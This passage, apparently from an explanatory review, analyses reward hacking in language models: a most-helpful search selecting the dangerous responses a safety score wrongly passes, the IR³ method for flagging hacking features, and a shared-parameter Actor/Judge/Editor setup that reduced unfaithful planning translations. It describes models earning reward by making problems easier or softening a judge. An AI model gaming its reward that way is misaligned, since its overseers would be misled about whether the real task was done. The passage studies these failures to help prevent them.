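A limit may even direct the search towards responses that the safety score gets wrong. Suppose the 100 most helpful of 1,000 possible responses are dangerous, and the cost model wrongly passes two of them. A response chosen at random from those that pass has only about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, but a system that chooses the most helpful one will choose one of the two dangerous ones.

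Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to separate the legitimate part of a reward from the part that a model exploits. They compare a model's responses before and after training to reconstruct the reward it seems to have learned, then break that reward into features. They flag the features that add unusually large amounts to the scores of known examples of reward hacking. In one version of the method, they retrain the model on the remaining features and limit the average contribution of the flagged ones, typically to 10–20% of its earlier level. They report that the method identifies hacking features with over 90% precision and keeps the model's abilities within 3% of the original. But the method needs examples of each kind of hacking, so an exploit that nobody has noticed may remain among the features they treat as legitimate.

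### Separate rewards in shared parameters

Developers who give a system separate rewards can use them to train one model or several. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) argues that sharing most of the parameters makes reward hacking harder. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate planning problems from English into a formal language, so that a solver program could look for a plan.

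The solver can check only the problem it receives. If the English instructions are to stack three blocks and the model's translation includes only two, the solver may find a valid plan for the wrong task. A model trained only on the solver's success can therefore earn reward by making problems easier.

Zhang and colleagues gave one model three roles:

- The Actor translates the problem. Its reward is 1 if the solver succeeds, plus 0.3 times the Judge's score.
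- The Judge predicts, as a score between 0 and 1, whether the solver will succeed.
- The Editor repairs failed translations, with up to five attempts. Its reward is 1 for eventual success, minus 0.1 for each attempt.

The roles share about 95% of the model's parameters, and each has about 1.67% to itself. The researchers measured how often the solver found a plan and how often the translation was also faithful to the original task:

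| Training | Solver succeeds | Succeeds and is faithful | Unfaithful share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's reward only | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Without the Judge | 44.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| All three roles | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Adding the Judge greatly reduced the share of unfaithful translations, which is surprising because the Judge learned only to predict the solver's result. A perfect Judge would repeat that result and give every solvable translation the same score. The actual Judge gave an average score of 0.76 to faithful translations that the solver could solve and 0.48 to unfaithful ones. Its prediction errors happened to correlate with faithfulness, so a more accurate Judge might help less.

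The theorem about shared parameters concerns how much a small change of fixed size to the model could raise the Actor's reward beyond what better translations would explain. Zhang and colleagues assume that hacking is equally likely to benefit from a change in any direction. The largest expected gain is then proportional to the square root of the number of independent directions in which the parameters can change.

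If the Actor is a separate model, all its parameters can change. In the shared model, Zhang and colleagues count only changes that leave the Judge and the Editor unaffected, and they assume that these changes are confined to the Actor's own 1.67% of the parameters. A separate Actor the same size as the shared model could therefore gain about 7.7 times as much from hacking (√(1/0.0167) ≈ 7.7).

That figure holds only if every change to the shared parameters affects the Judge or the Editor. The proof also covers the case where some directions of change affect neither, and it counts those directions as free. If half of the shared directions are free, the shared model's potential gain is about 70% of the separate Actor's, instead of 13%. Training used about 12,000 solver runs, which can test only a tiny fraction of the billions of directions in which the parameters could change, so the protection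 in practice may be much smaller than the theorem suggests.

The theorem also leaves out changes that affect the Judge. One such change might make the Judge more lenient, which would raise the Actor's reward without improving its translations. An Actor with its own parameters can't change the Judge in this way. The Judge's training on the solver's results should correct some of this leniency, but the theorem doesn't measure how much. The theorem also covers only small changes around one point, while training makes many changes in succession.

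Zhang and colleagues tried three separate models on Mystery BlocksWorld, a set of block-stacking problems with disguised names, and they solved 0% of the problems, while the shared model solved 71%. Without this training, the same Qwen model had solved 32% with prompting and a solver, so the separate models seem to have failed to learn the task. The result doesn't show that they hacked their rewards, because a hacking model would have satisfied the solver with unfaithful translations. To test the theorem, researchers would need separate models that learn to satisfy the solver, and could then compare how often they and the shared model translate unfaithfully.
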